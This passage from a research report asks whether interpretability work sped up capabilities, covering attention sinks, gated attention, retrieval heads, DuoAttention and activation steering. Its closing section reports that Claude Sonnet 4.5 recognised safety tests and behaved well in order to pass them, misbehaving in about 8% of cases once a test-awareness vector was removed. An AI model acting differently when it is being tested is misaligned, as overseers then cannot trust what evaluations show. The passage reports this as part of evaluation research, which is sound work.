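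Chan's other point, that interpretability had not produced an advance of this kind, holds up better. The link between induction heads and Kimi K3 has many steps. Olsson and colleagues influenced H3, which influenced Mamba. Gated DeltaNet was designed to improve on Mamba-2, and Moonshot extended Gated DeltaNet. The recall tests provide a second link, from H3 to *Zoology* to *Kimi Linear*. Both links are documented, but at each step researchers also drew on a great deal of work unrelated to interpretability.

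### What the induction-heads paper added

Nearly every part of the current hybrids is older than the paper, which came out in March 2022. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced linear attention in 2020, and Gu and colleagues published S4, the state space model that led to S4D, in 2021. In 2014, Alex Graves and colleagues used associative recall to test a neural network with an external memory. Fu and colleagues trace their version of the task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

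The delta rule is the best evidence that recall would have guided these designs anyway. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber added it to linear attention in February 2021 because they worried that a fixed-size memory would run out of room. They tested it on an artificial task in which a model had to retrieve the value stored with a key. So a recall test helped produce the update rule in today's Kimi and Qwen models a year before Anthropic's paper.

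Researchers had also independently found H3's other main component, the shift layer. With a simple choice of its parameters, this layer is a short convolution over the keys. In September 2021, David So and colleagues at Google published *Primer*, a transformer they had improved through automated search. One of the search's two main changes was to add a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. Kimi Linear has short convolutions in the same place, and removing them raises its perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70. Google researchers had also already tried mixing attention layers into GSS by mid-2022, with no apparent help from research on induction heads.

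Anthropic's paper gave designers a reason to take the old associative recall test seriously, when they might previously have dismissed it as a toy problem. Olsson and colleagues argued that the same operation accounts for much of what makes large language models useful, and they described a two-step mechanism that a designer could copy with parts that need less compute. This probably helped Fu and colleagues find the right combination sooner. The improvement from GSS's 24.0 to H3's 21.0 was large for a model without attention, and some people may have kept working on state space models because of it instead of giving up.

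Someone would probably have reached the same conclusion within about a year by measuring where these models fail on real text. *Zoology* did this in 2023, although its researchers came from the group that had built H3. Other recurrent language models, such as the open-source RWKV and Microsoft's RetNet, were also improving without H3. If the paper had never appeared, Mamba could plausibly have been delayed by several months. The delay to the hybrids of 2025 and 2026 would probably have been shorter, because their update rule has separate origins and the rising cost of processing long texts gave every developer a reason to look for a cheaper alternative to attention.

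Even a short delay could matter more than the 1.16× training gain suggests, because that figure does not include the gain in reinforcement learning. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating long answers, which *Kimi Linear* gives as a main reason for the design. A layer that makes generation several times cheaper lets a developer run more of this training for the same money.

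## Attention analysis and cheaper inference

In two other cases, researchers worked out what attention heads were doing and used the answer to make models cheaper or more stable. This took far fewer steps than getting from induction heads to the hybrid models of 2026. In one case, researchers first found that heads often give most of their weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. In the other, they first found that only a few heads retrieve information from far back in a long text. Most of the people involved were engineers at universities and AI companies who wanted efficient models and stated no safety aim.

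### Attention sinks

An attention head gives a score to each token it can see, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_n)).

Here a_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. The weights always add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. For example, a head that links pronouns to nouns has no link to make when the current token is a comma. Spreading the weight evenly would mix in information from unrelated tokens. In training, such heads learn to put it on a token whose value vector contributes very little.

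That token is usually the first one. A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the first token is the only one available at every position. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They replaced the first four tokens of a book with line breaks and found that these worked almost as well, so a sink's position matters much more than its meaning.

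Later research mostly supports this explanation. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up to one. The details seem to differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that removing one set of parameters, the query biases, nearly eliminates the sink in GPT-2. Meta's Llama models have no query biases but still have strong sinks.

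### StreamingLLM

The discovery came out of an engineering problem. In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao of MIT was an intern at Meta, assigned to make a model handle conversations longer than the texts it was trained on. The obvious method is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens in the cache and deletes the rest. According to Xiao's own account, MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, models began producing nonsense as soon as the first few tokens left the cache.

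For example, suppose that a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 1,000 other tokens a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the first token gets 75% of the weight and the others share 25%. If the first token disappears, the others share 100%, and irrelevant information enters the head's output at four times its usual strength. This happens in many heads at once, and training did not prepare the model for it.

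The solution, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and slides the window over the rest. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache. Perplexity was 5,158 with an ordinary sliding window and 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. The damage from losing the first tokens varied a lot between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity was 17.9 without them and 12.1 with them. With StreamingLLM, models from four families remained stable over 4 million tokens.

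StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast, but only compared with a method that recomputes the keys and values of its whole window for every new token. That method's work grows with the square of the window's length. Xiao and colleagues chose it for the comparison because no other existing method gave acceptable results. StreamingLLM is no faster than an ordinary sliding window, whose results were not acceptable.

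StreamingLLM also doesn't give a model a longer memory. In one test with a cache of 2,048 tokens, a model answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. StreamingLLM therefore suits long chats that rely only on recent messages, but is unsuitable for questions about a document too long to fit in the cache.

Software developers adopted it quickly. Intel added it to a library in October 2023, Hugging Face followed in December, and NVIDIA included it in TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models, in January 2024.

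### A sink inside the model

Xiao and colleagues also recommended training future models with a dedicated sink token. They trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch and found that a model with a special learned token at the start of every text needed only that token as a sink, while an ordinary model needed several.

OpenAI used a simpler version in its open-weight gpt-oss models, which have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says they trained on "trillions of tokens". Each head has one learned number, s, in the denominator of its softmax:

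weight of token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(s) + exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_n)).

The weights can now add up to less than one. If every score is far below s, the head gives almost no attention to anything. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds only 2,304 numbers, one per head.

A built-in sink is especially useful in a model like gpt-oss, where half the layers see only the last 128 tokens. Once a text is longer than that, heads in those layers can no longer see the first token. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model that lacks the extra term. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that the same term "dramatically" improved models that mix sliding-window and full attention, enough to match or beat models with full attention in every layer. So the term may have let developers use sliding-window layers, which need less compute,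 without losing quality.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), from another Chinese company, however, reports that the learned sink did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity, and that the first token remained the main sink in some heads. MiniMax left the term out. Its heads could evidently still attend to the first token, so a replacement was probably less necessary.

OpenAI's model card describes the term as similar to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", and cites a source for each. Evan Miller proposed the second idea, adding 1 to the softmax denominator, in a July 2023 blog post, two months before the StreamingLLM paper. OpenAI's formula is Miller's with a learned number in place of the 1. The HAN Lab post says OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, which is stronger than the card's wording. Still, the card cites the paper in the sentence that describes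 the component, which is good evidence of influence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also lists the StreamingLLM paper among its references, but that alone shows only that its designers knew of the idea.

### Gated attention

The learned sink is mathematically the same as a gate on the head's output. If Z is the sum of exp(a_1) to exp(a_n), the new weight is

exp(a_j) / (exp(s) + Z) = [exp(a_j) / Z] × [Z / (exp(s) + Z)].

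The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token, so it scales the head's entire output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence.

Alibaba's Qwen team had already tried a more flexible gate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The gate multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. The team compared more than 30 variants. Most were mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows six of these models.

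| Gate | Average weight on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Head output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| Head output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Head output, same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| Values, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Head output, gate never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1% |

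The best gate added 201 million parameters but increased running time by less than 2%. Using the same number of parameters for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

By the rough conversion used for H3, the improvement from 6.026 to 5.761 equals about 1.65 times the compute, or 3.4 months of progress at the sixfold rate. Other experiments showed smaller gains. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, which equals about 1.09 times the compute, or half a month of progress. This estimate may be too low, because a small model that has already seen about 2,000 tokens per parameter improves very slowly with more training.

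The gate also made training more stable. A 48-layer model without it failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated version trained normally and did slightly better than it had at a lower rate. Stability matters a lot to developers of large models because a failed run can waste weeks of compute.

The table suggests that these gains should not be credited to the discovery of attention sinks. Gating the values left about 30% of the weight on the first token and still produced more than three quarters of the perplexity gain. A gate that left the sink almost intact produced nearly half of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to nonlinearity. An ordinary head applies two matrices in a row, one to produce the values and one to process the output, and these are equivalent to a single matrix. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.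 They also credit sparsity. The best gates are close to zero most of the time and filter out information the current token doesn't need.

Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. The Qwen team extended the context of two models, one ordinary and one gated, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by changing how they represent position. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model then scored 31.7 on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, and the gated model scored 58.8. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. The team suspects that the ordinary model's sinks adapt badly to the new way of representing position, but says it has no rigorous explanation.

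Several large models now use gated attention. The published abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* says that Qwen3-Next uses the best version. Raschka, in *gated attention*, also finds it in Qwen3.5 and in Trinity Large, which has no recurrent layers. Kimi K3 probably has a gate too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) proposes a test that would separate the effect of K3's gate from that of its hybrid design.

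The Qwen team wanted to know why some complicated attention designs worked nearly as well when its researchers removed everything except the gate. Its work did not start from sinks. Gates have been common in neural networks since the LSTM of 1997. In June 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues also used gates to help attention heads "do nothing", because the extreme activations that go with sinks make it hard to store a model in low-precision numbers. Knowledge about sinks helped to explain the gate's effects, but someone would almost certainly have tried the gate without that knowledge.

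### Retrieval heads

A common test of long-text ability hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks the model a question about that sentence. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that find the needle. One needle was a tip that visitors to San Francisco should eat a sandwich in Dolores Park when the weather is good.

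The researchers counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its highest attention weight to a token in the needle and the model produced that token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine out of ten scores 0.9. They averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model.

Across four families of models with very different numbers of heads, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Further training changed little. For example, a model extended to 80,000 tokens used mostly the same retrieval heads as the original.

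To check that these heads caused the behaviour, Wu and colleagues switched them off. With the top 50 heads disabled (about 5% of the total), every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling other heads chosen at random did much less damage. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluent English but made up an answer. Disabling them also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model must keep referring back to the question.

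The researchers noted a practical use for this finding in the same paper. For Llama-2-7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up more than 50 GB. If only 5% of heads use information from far back in the text, a developer might be able to delete most of the cache for the other heads. The researchers left this for future work.

### DuoAttention

Six months later, *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) implemented the idea. Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu worked on both papers. DuoAttention keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and applies StreamingLLM to all other heads, which keep only the sink tokens and the most recent ones.

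The DuoAttention team chose the heads differently from Wu and colleagues. They gave each head a number α between 0 and 1 and replaced its output with

α × (output with full cache) + (1 − α) × (output with sinks and recent tokens only).

They then froze the model and trained only these numbers, on long texts containing ten hidden passkeys that the model had to repeat. The training kept the model's internal state close to the original while a penalty pushed every α towards zero. Heads whose α stayed high needed the full cache. This worked better than choosing heads by their attention patterns, because it measured how much each head affected the result.

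Llama-2-7B needed a full cache for 25% of its heads, well above the 5% one might expect from Wu and colleagues' figures, and Llama-3-8B needed one for 50%. In Llama-3-8B, groups of four heads share their keys and values, so a group must keep the full cache if any of its heads needs it.

The saving is easy to calculate for Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Each one stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, or 512 bytes in all. With a text of 100,000 tokens, 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, the memory is:

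| | Full cache for all heads | Full cache for a quarter of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a full cache | 1,024 × 100,000 × 512 bytes = 52.4 GB | 256 × 100,000 × 512 bytes = 13.1 GB |
| Other heads | none | 768 × 320 × 512 bytes = 0.1 GB |
| Model parameters | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Total | 65.9 GB | 26.7 GB |

The cache shrinks almost fourfold, but total memory shrinks only 2.5-fold, because the parameters take up as much space as before. This is close to what the DuoAttention team measured:

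| Largest reported saving | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2.55× | 1.67× |
| Speed of writing each token | 2.18× | 1.50× |
| Speed of reading the prompt | 1.73× | 1.63× |

Accuracy hardly changed for Llama-3-8B, which averaged 40.2 on 21 long-text tasks, compared with 40.1 for the full model. Llama-2-7B had larger savings, but its average dropped from 37.5 to 34.5. Three other methods with the same amount of cache did worse, scoring between 26.8 and 29.8.

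There is much less public evidence that leading developers use DuoAttention than there is for learned sinks or gates. DuoAttention is also less useful in hybrid models, because most of their layers have no growing cache to shrink.

### Running costs and ability

StreamingLLM and DuoAttention work on models that are already trained, so they have no compute-equivalent gain. At best, the model gives the same answers for less money. For example, once Llama-2-7B's parameters are loaded, a chip with 80 GB of memory has room for one conversation of 100,000 tokens with a full cache, or about five with DuoAttention. A company can then serve more customers with the same chip, but the model is no better at mathematics or programming.

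Gated attention, by contrast, produces a better model from the same training compute. As Raschka points out, the gate does not shrink the cache or reduce the compute that attention needs over long texts. The learned sink in gpt-oss can make both training and inference more efficient, since it makes layers that need less compute good enough to replace layers that need more from the start of training.

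For someone worried about how soon very capable systems will arrive, training gains matter more than lower running costs, because training gains directly raise what a developer can build with a given budget. Lower running costs can speed progress indirectly, by bringing in revenue for the next model, letting a model reason for longer at the same price, and making reinforcement learning cheaper. The size of the savings depends on the length of the text. At 2,000 tokens, the cache of Llama-2-7B is only about 1 GB, and DuoAttention would save less than 5% of total memory.

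### What the engineers took from safety research

These findings are unusually easy to trace to products. The StreamingLLM paper contains both the discovery and the method, and OpenAI cites it in the sentence describing its own version. Two researchers helped both to discover retrieval heads and to design DuoAttention. These cases are strong evidence that studying what a network computes can help engineers improve it.

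These examples are weak evidence about safety research's effect on capabilities. The StreamingLLM paper cites neither Olsson and colleagues nor Anthropic's earlier work on transformer circuits. It builds on other attempts to understand attention, and the HAN Lab post traces the idea to a 2019 study by Kevin Clark and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook. They found that the language model BERT put a surprising amount of attention on punctuation and separator tokens, apparently as a way of doing nothing. Qiu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues once, along with three other papers, for the general point that different attention heads do different things.

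Researchers would also have found the attention sink without Xiao. Miller and Bondarenko had described the underlying problem by July 2023. In August, Chi Han and colleagues published LM-Infinite, which also keeps the first tokens and a window of recent ones. Researchers working on image models at Meta found a similar effect that summer. The StreamingLLM paper therefore probably sped up the arrival of its own method by weeks, and of learned sinks by a few months at most.

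The work on retrieval heads drew partly on safety research. Wu and colleagues say they took "important inspiration" from two earlier works, including Anthropic's paper on induction heads. They reasoned that if special heads account for in-context learning, other special heads might account for finding information in a long text. The other work is CopyNet, a 2016 network unrelated to safety that was designed to copy words from its input. The DuoAttention paper cites Wu and colleagues and Clark and colleagues, but not the induction-heads paper.

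Even this influence was probably not essential. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues had shown that a few specialised heads contributed most to a translation model's performance, and that they could remove most of the others with little loss. FastGen, a method from October 2023, already varied the amount of cache for each head according to its attention pattern. Once the needle test became popular in late 2023, checking which heads found the needle was a natural next step. Anthropic's paper may have helped Wu and colleagues take that step a few months sooner. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses their retrieval score to try to make models better at handling long texts.

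## Steering models through their activations

Most of the people who studied attention sinks and retrieval heads wanted cheaper models, while activation steering came much more directly from people worried about AI safety. It changes a trained model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Safety researchers hoped it would make models more honest or less harmful, but a vector that made a model reason better would also improve its capabilities with very little extra compute.

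### How to make a steering vector

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as cheerful and gloomy film reviews.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other: v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).
4. While the model answers a new prompt, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv.

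The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose a layer's activations contained only two numbers. Two cheerful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two gloomy ones give (−1, 2) and (−3, 0), which average (−2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (6, 1). The first number tracks mood, while the small difference in the second is an accident of the prompts.

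Now suppose that the second number records whether the subject of the sentence is singular (positive) or plural (negative). The model is about to continue two gloomy reviews. One begins "The ending", with activation (−2, 4), and the other "The actors", with activation (−2, −4). Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer reads it, so only the proportions matter. The next layer receives:

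| α | "The ending" | "The actors" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.45, 0.89) | (−0.45, −0.89) |
| 0.5 | (0.22, 0.98) | (0.27, −0.96) |
| 5 | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.00, 0.04) |

At α = 0.5, the mood becomes cheerful and the grammar stays intact. At α = 5, the mood is so strong relative to everything else that the next layer receives nearly the same input for both sentences. The accidental part of v has also made "The actors" slightly singular. The model might write "The actors was wonderful", or repeat cheerful words whatever the sentence needs. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a large α can damage much more than grammar.

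### The methods of 2023

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used the simplest version, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Some of them worked at Anthropic or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They called the technique an alignment method in their announcement, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*.

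In the paper, Turner and colleagues put capabilities first, arguing that models have abilities that prompts fail to bring out and offering steering as a way to reach them. But they doubted that steering could "teach a model a new skill". Their experiments were about tone and topic, and they had not tested steering's effect on reasoning. When Meta's Llama 3 continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%. It also made the writing less natural, raising its perplexity, as measured by another model, from 6 to 15. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024) averaged over many pairs of prompts, as in the procedure above, and reported only a minimal loss of capabilities.

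In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to steer models toward a harder target, truthfulness. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B. The best probe could tell true answers from false ones 83% of the time, even though the model often gave the false ones. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this doubled a combined score for truthful and informative answers, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When the shift was too large, the score fell again because the model increasingly answered "I have no comment."

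The same vectors also raised LLaMA-7B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 35.7% to 40.2%. This is better evidence of a capability gain than the TruthfulQA result, because the researchers had not tuned anything on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, however, LLaMA-7B scored higher with a few worked examples in the prompt (49.5%) than with steering (43.5%), and it scored 51.4% with both.

Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.48. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, that is like cutting the training compute about 15-fold. The comparison is unfair, since nobody needs a truthfulness vector to predict web pages, and a user can switch it off. But Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues also found harm on more realistic tasks, where steering sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the pretraining compute would.

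In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) computed a separate vector for each input by running the model on it with two contrasting instructions, one honest and one dishonest, and taking the difference between the activations. This method needs extra computation for every answer, but it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the standard method.

Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and, unusually, their appendix assesses the paper's own effect on capabilities. They argue that the model stays fixed and steering only nudges its behaviour, so the work is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". The danger they name is that developers may race harder if people worry less about deceptive AI.

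Their conclusion fits their results, but the fact that steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged is not enough to establish it. Asking a model to think step by step also leaves the parameters unchanged, and Turner and colleagues cite it as a case where a better way of using a model greatly raised its scores. Whether steering could do the same would need to be tested.

The technique would almost certainly have appeared without the safety researchers. Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed a similar method independently, and the two groups published within weeks of each other. Both methods had predecessors that were not aimed at safety. In 2016, researchers made faces in generated images smile by adding a vector, and by 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues were controlling the text of language models by changing the models' activations. Safety researchers made steering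 simpler and more popular, but probably did not bring it forward by much more than a year.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require a researcher to know which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find directions without that. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

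Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and each f gives the strength of a feature in the current text. Training rewards an accurate copy but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can steer towards feature 3 by adding αd₃.

For one day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. This version brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

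AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers introduced in January 2025, compared such features with simpler methods. It tested them on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

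| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector found by training) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

In AxBench, asking the model to mention the concept worked best by a wide margin, and the most elaborate method came last. The benchmark measures how well a method controls a model's output, so it doesn't show whether steering can improve reasoning. But it gives developers little reason to choose steering when a sentence in the prompt works better.

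Sparse autoencoders later came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure. Much of the original failure therefore came from picking features by unreliable labels. But using supervision gives up a large part of the method's appeal, which was that it could find concepts without it. LoRA was also still well behind prompting on the original scores.

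### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who described the work in March 2025, expected a detector built on a few clean features to handle new tricks better than a probe with access to every activation, which might rely on irrelevant details.

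Instead, the ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on new tricks. A detector using one feature could not fit its training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe given the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one given the originals, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information.

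Other tests support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at tasks that had looked promising for them, such as spotting poor data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

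Smith and colleagues gave the research a lower priority but did not call it useless. In December 2025 the team went further and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks for now and would judge methods by their results on concrete safety-related tasks. Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but do worse than plain steering vectors and probes when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

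The team had good reason to want sparse autoencoders to work, and it chose the task partly to suit them, but its specialists still couldn't beat a linear probe. Engineers trying to improve a product had even less to gain from the method. The negative result does not extend to simple steering vectors, which performed fairly well in these comparisons.

### Steering a base model to reason

The best evidence that steering can raise ability comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). A base model has finished pretraining but has had no further training. A reasoning model starts from a base model and learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Venhoff and colleagues studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to see how close steering could bring each base model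 to its reasoning counterpart.

They first trained very small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they kept, on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its work. The features corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector for the base model for each kind of step.

The combined system runs both models, and the base model writes the text. The system steers the base model only when the two models would choose different next tokens. The autoencoder then uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. A small network sets the vector's strength.

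The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The first four reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The two R1-Distill models were trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with both methods.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
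|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
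| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

Steering closed about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-learning pairs and 11% for the imitation pairs, averaged across this test, GSM8K (school word problems) and another set of competition problems. Small models and easy problems raise the 76% figure considerably. For the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models on the two harder tests, the average falls to about 52%.

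Control experiments show that the content of the vectors matters. In the two reinforcement-learning pairs tested, steering closed about 77% of the gap on average across GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones. They argue that the steering signal contains too little information to supply the answers, which seems right. A choice among 15 categories conveys at most four bits, and the system makes one at no more than about an eighth of the tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. The system also chooses when and how strongly to steer, but the base model must still do the arithmetic.

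On this evidence, steering draws out ability that the model already gained in pretraining. Steering raised the 32-billion-parameter base model from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, but Alibaba had reported about 93% for the same model with four worked examples in the prompt. Much of the ability that steering recovered was therefore also available through good prompting.

The system also doesn't give developers an easier way to build a reasoning model, because it needs a finished one to train the vectors and to decide when to use them. A developer who has that model would run it alone, since it scores higher and costs less than running two models together.

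The finding itself could still lead to a capability gain. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, it may be possible to teach that with less compute, and Venhoff and colleagues mention more efficient development of reasoning models as a possible use. They also cite Jake Ward and colleagues, who recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with rank-one adapters, which make about the smallest change possible to a weight matrix. Such adapters save memory, but reinforcement learning still has to generate long attempts at problems, which takes most of its compute.

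The project had close ties to safety research. MATS supported it, and Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both of DeepMind's interpretability team, advised on it. Yet the impact statement describes the paper's goal as advancing machine learning and highlights no particular consequences. If someone builds a cheaper training method on this result, it will be a clear example of a capability externality.

### Later work on reasoning

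Some researchers now steer models explicitly to improve their reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies syllogisms, where models often confuse a valid argument with a believable conclusion. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, though its conclusion is false. Small trained components steered the model towards judging only the form of the argument. In relative terms, written step-by-step reasoning scored 12% to 64% lower than steering, while fine-tuning scored between 7% lower and 7% higher. Fine-tuning matched or slightly beat steering on the Qwen and Gemma models but scored lower on Mistral-7B.

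This is a real improvement on a narrow task. According to the paper, step-by-step reasoning usually helps, so syllogisms are an unusual case. Steering here removes a bias instead of extending what the model can work out. *Control Reinforcement Learning* covers a wider range of tasks. It trains a controller to choose a sparse autoencoder feature for each token, and reports improvements on tests including MMLU and GSM8K for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which is far from a frontier model.

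Other methods try to make reasoning more efficient. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes ReBalance, which adjusts a vector as the model works to keep it from stopping too early or going on too long. The paper's own method steers the model towards steps that make progress, to raise the chance that one of its attempts succeeds. It also describes safety applications of steering, such as controlling when a model refuses a request. Capability researchers have clearly taken up steering, regardless of who made it popular.

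### Steering at AI companies

The best-documented use by a leading developer was in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic found that the model no longer misbehaved at all in the company's existing safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, the vector was just the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".

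That use made the evaluation more informative but did not change the released model. The Golden Gate demonstration reached the public, but it made Claude less useful. There is no well-known case of steering being used to make a commercial model more capable.

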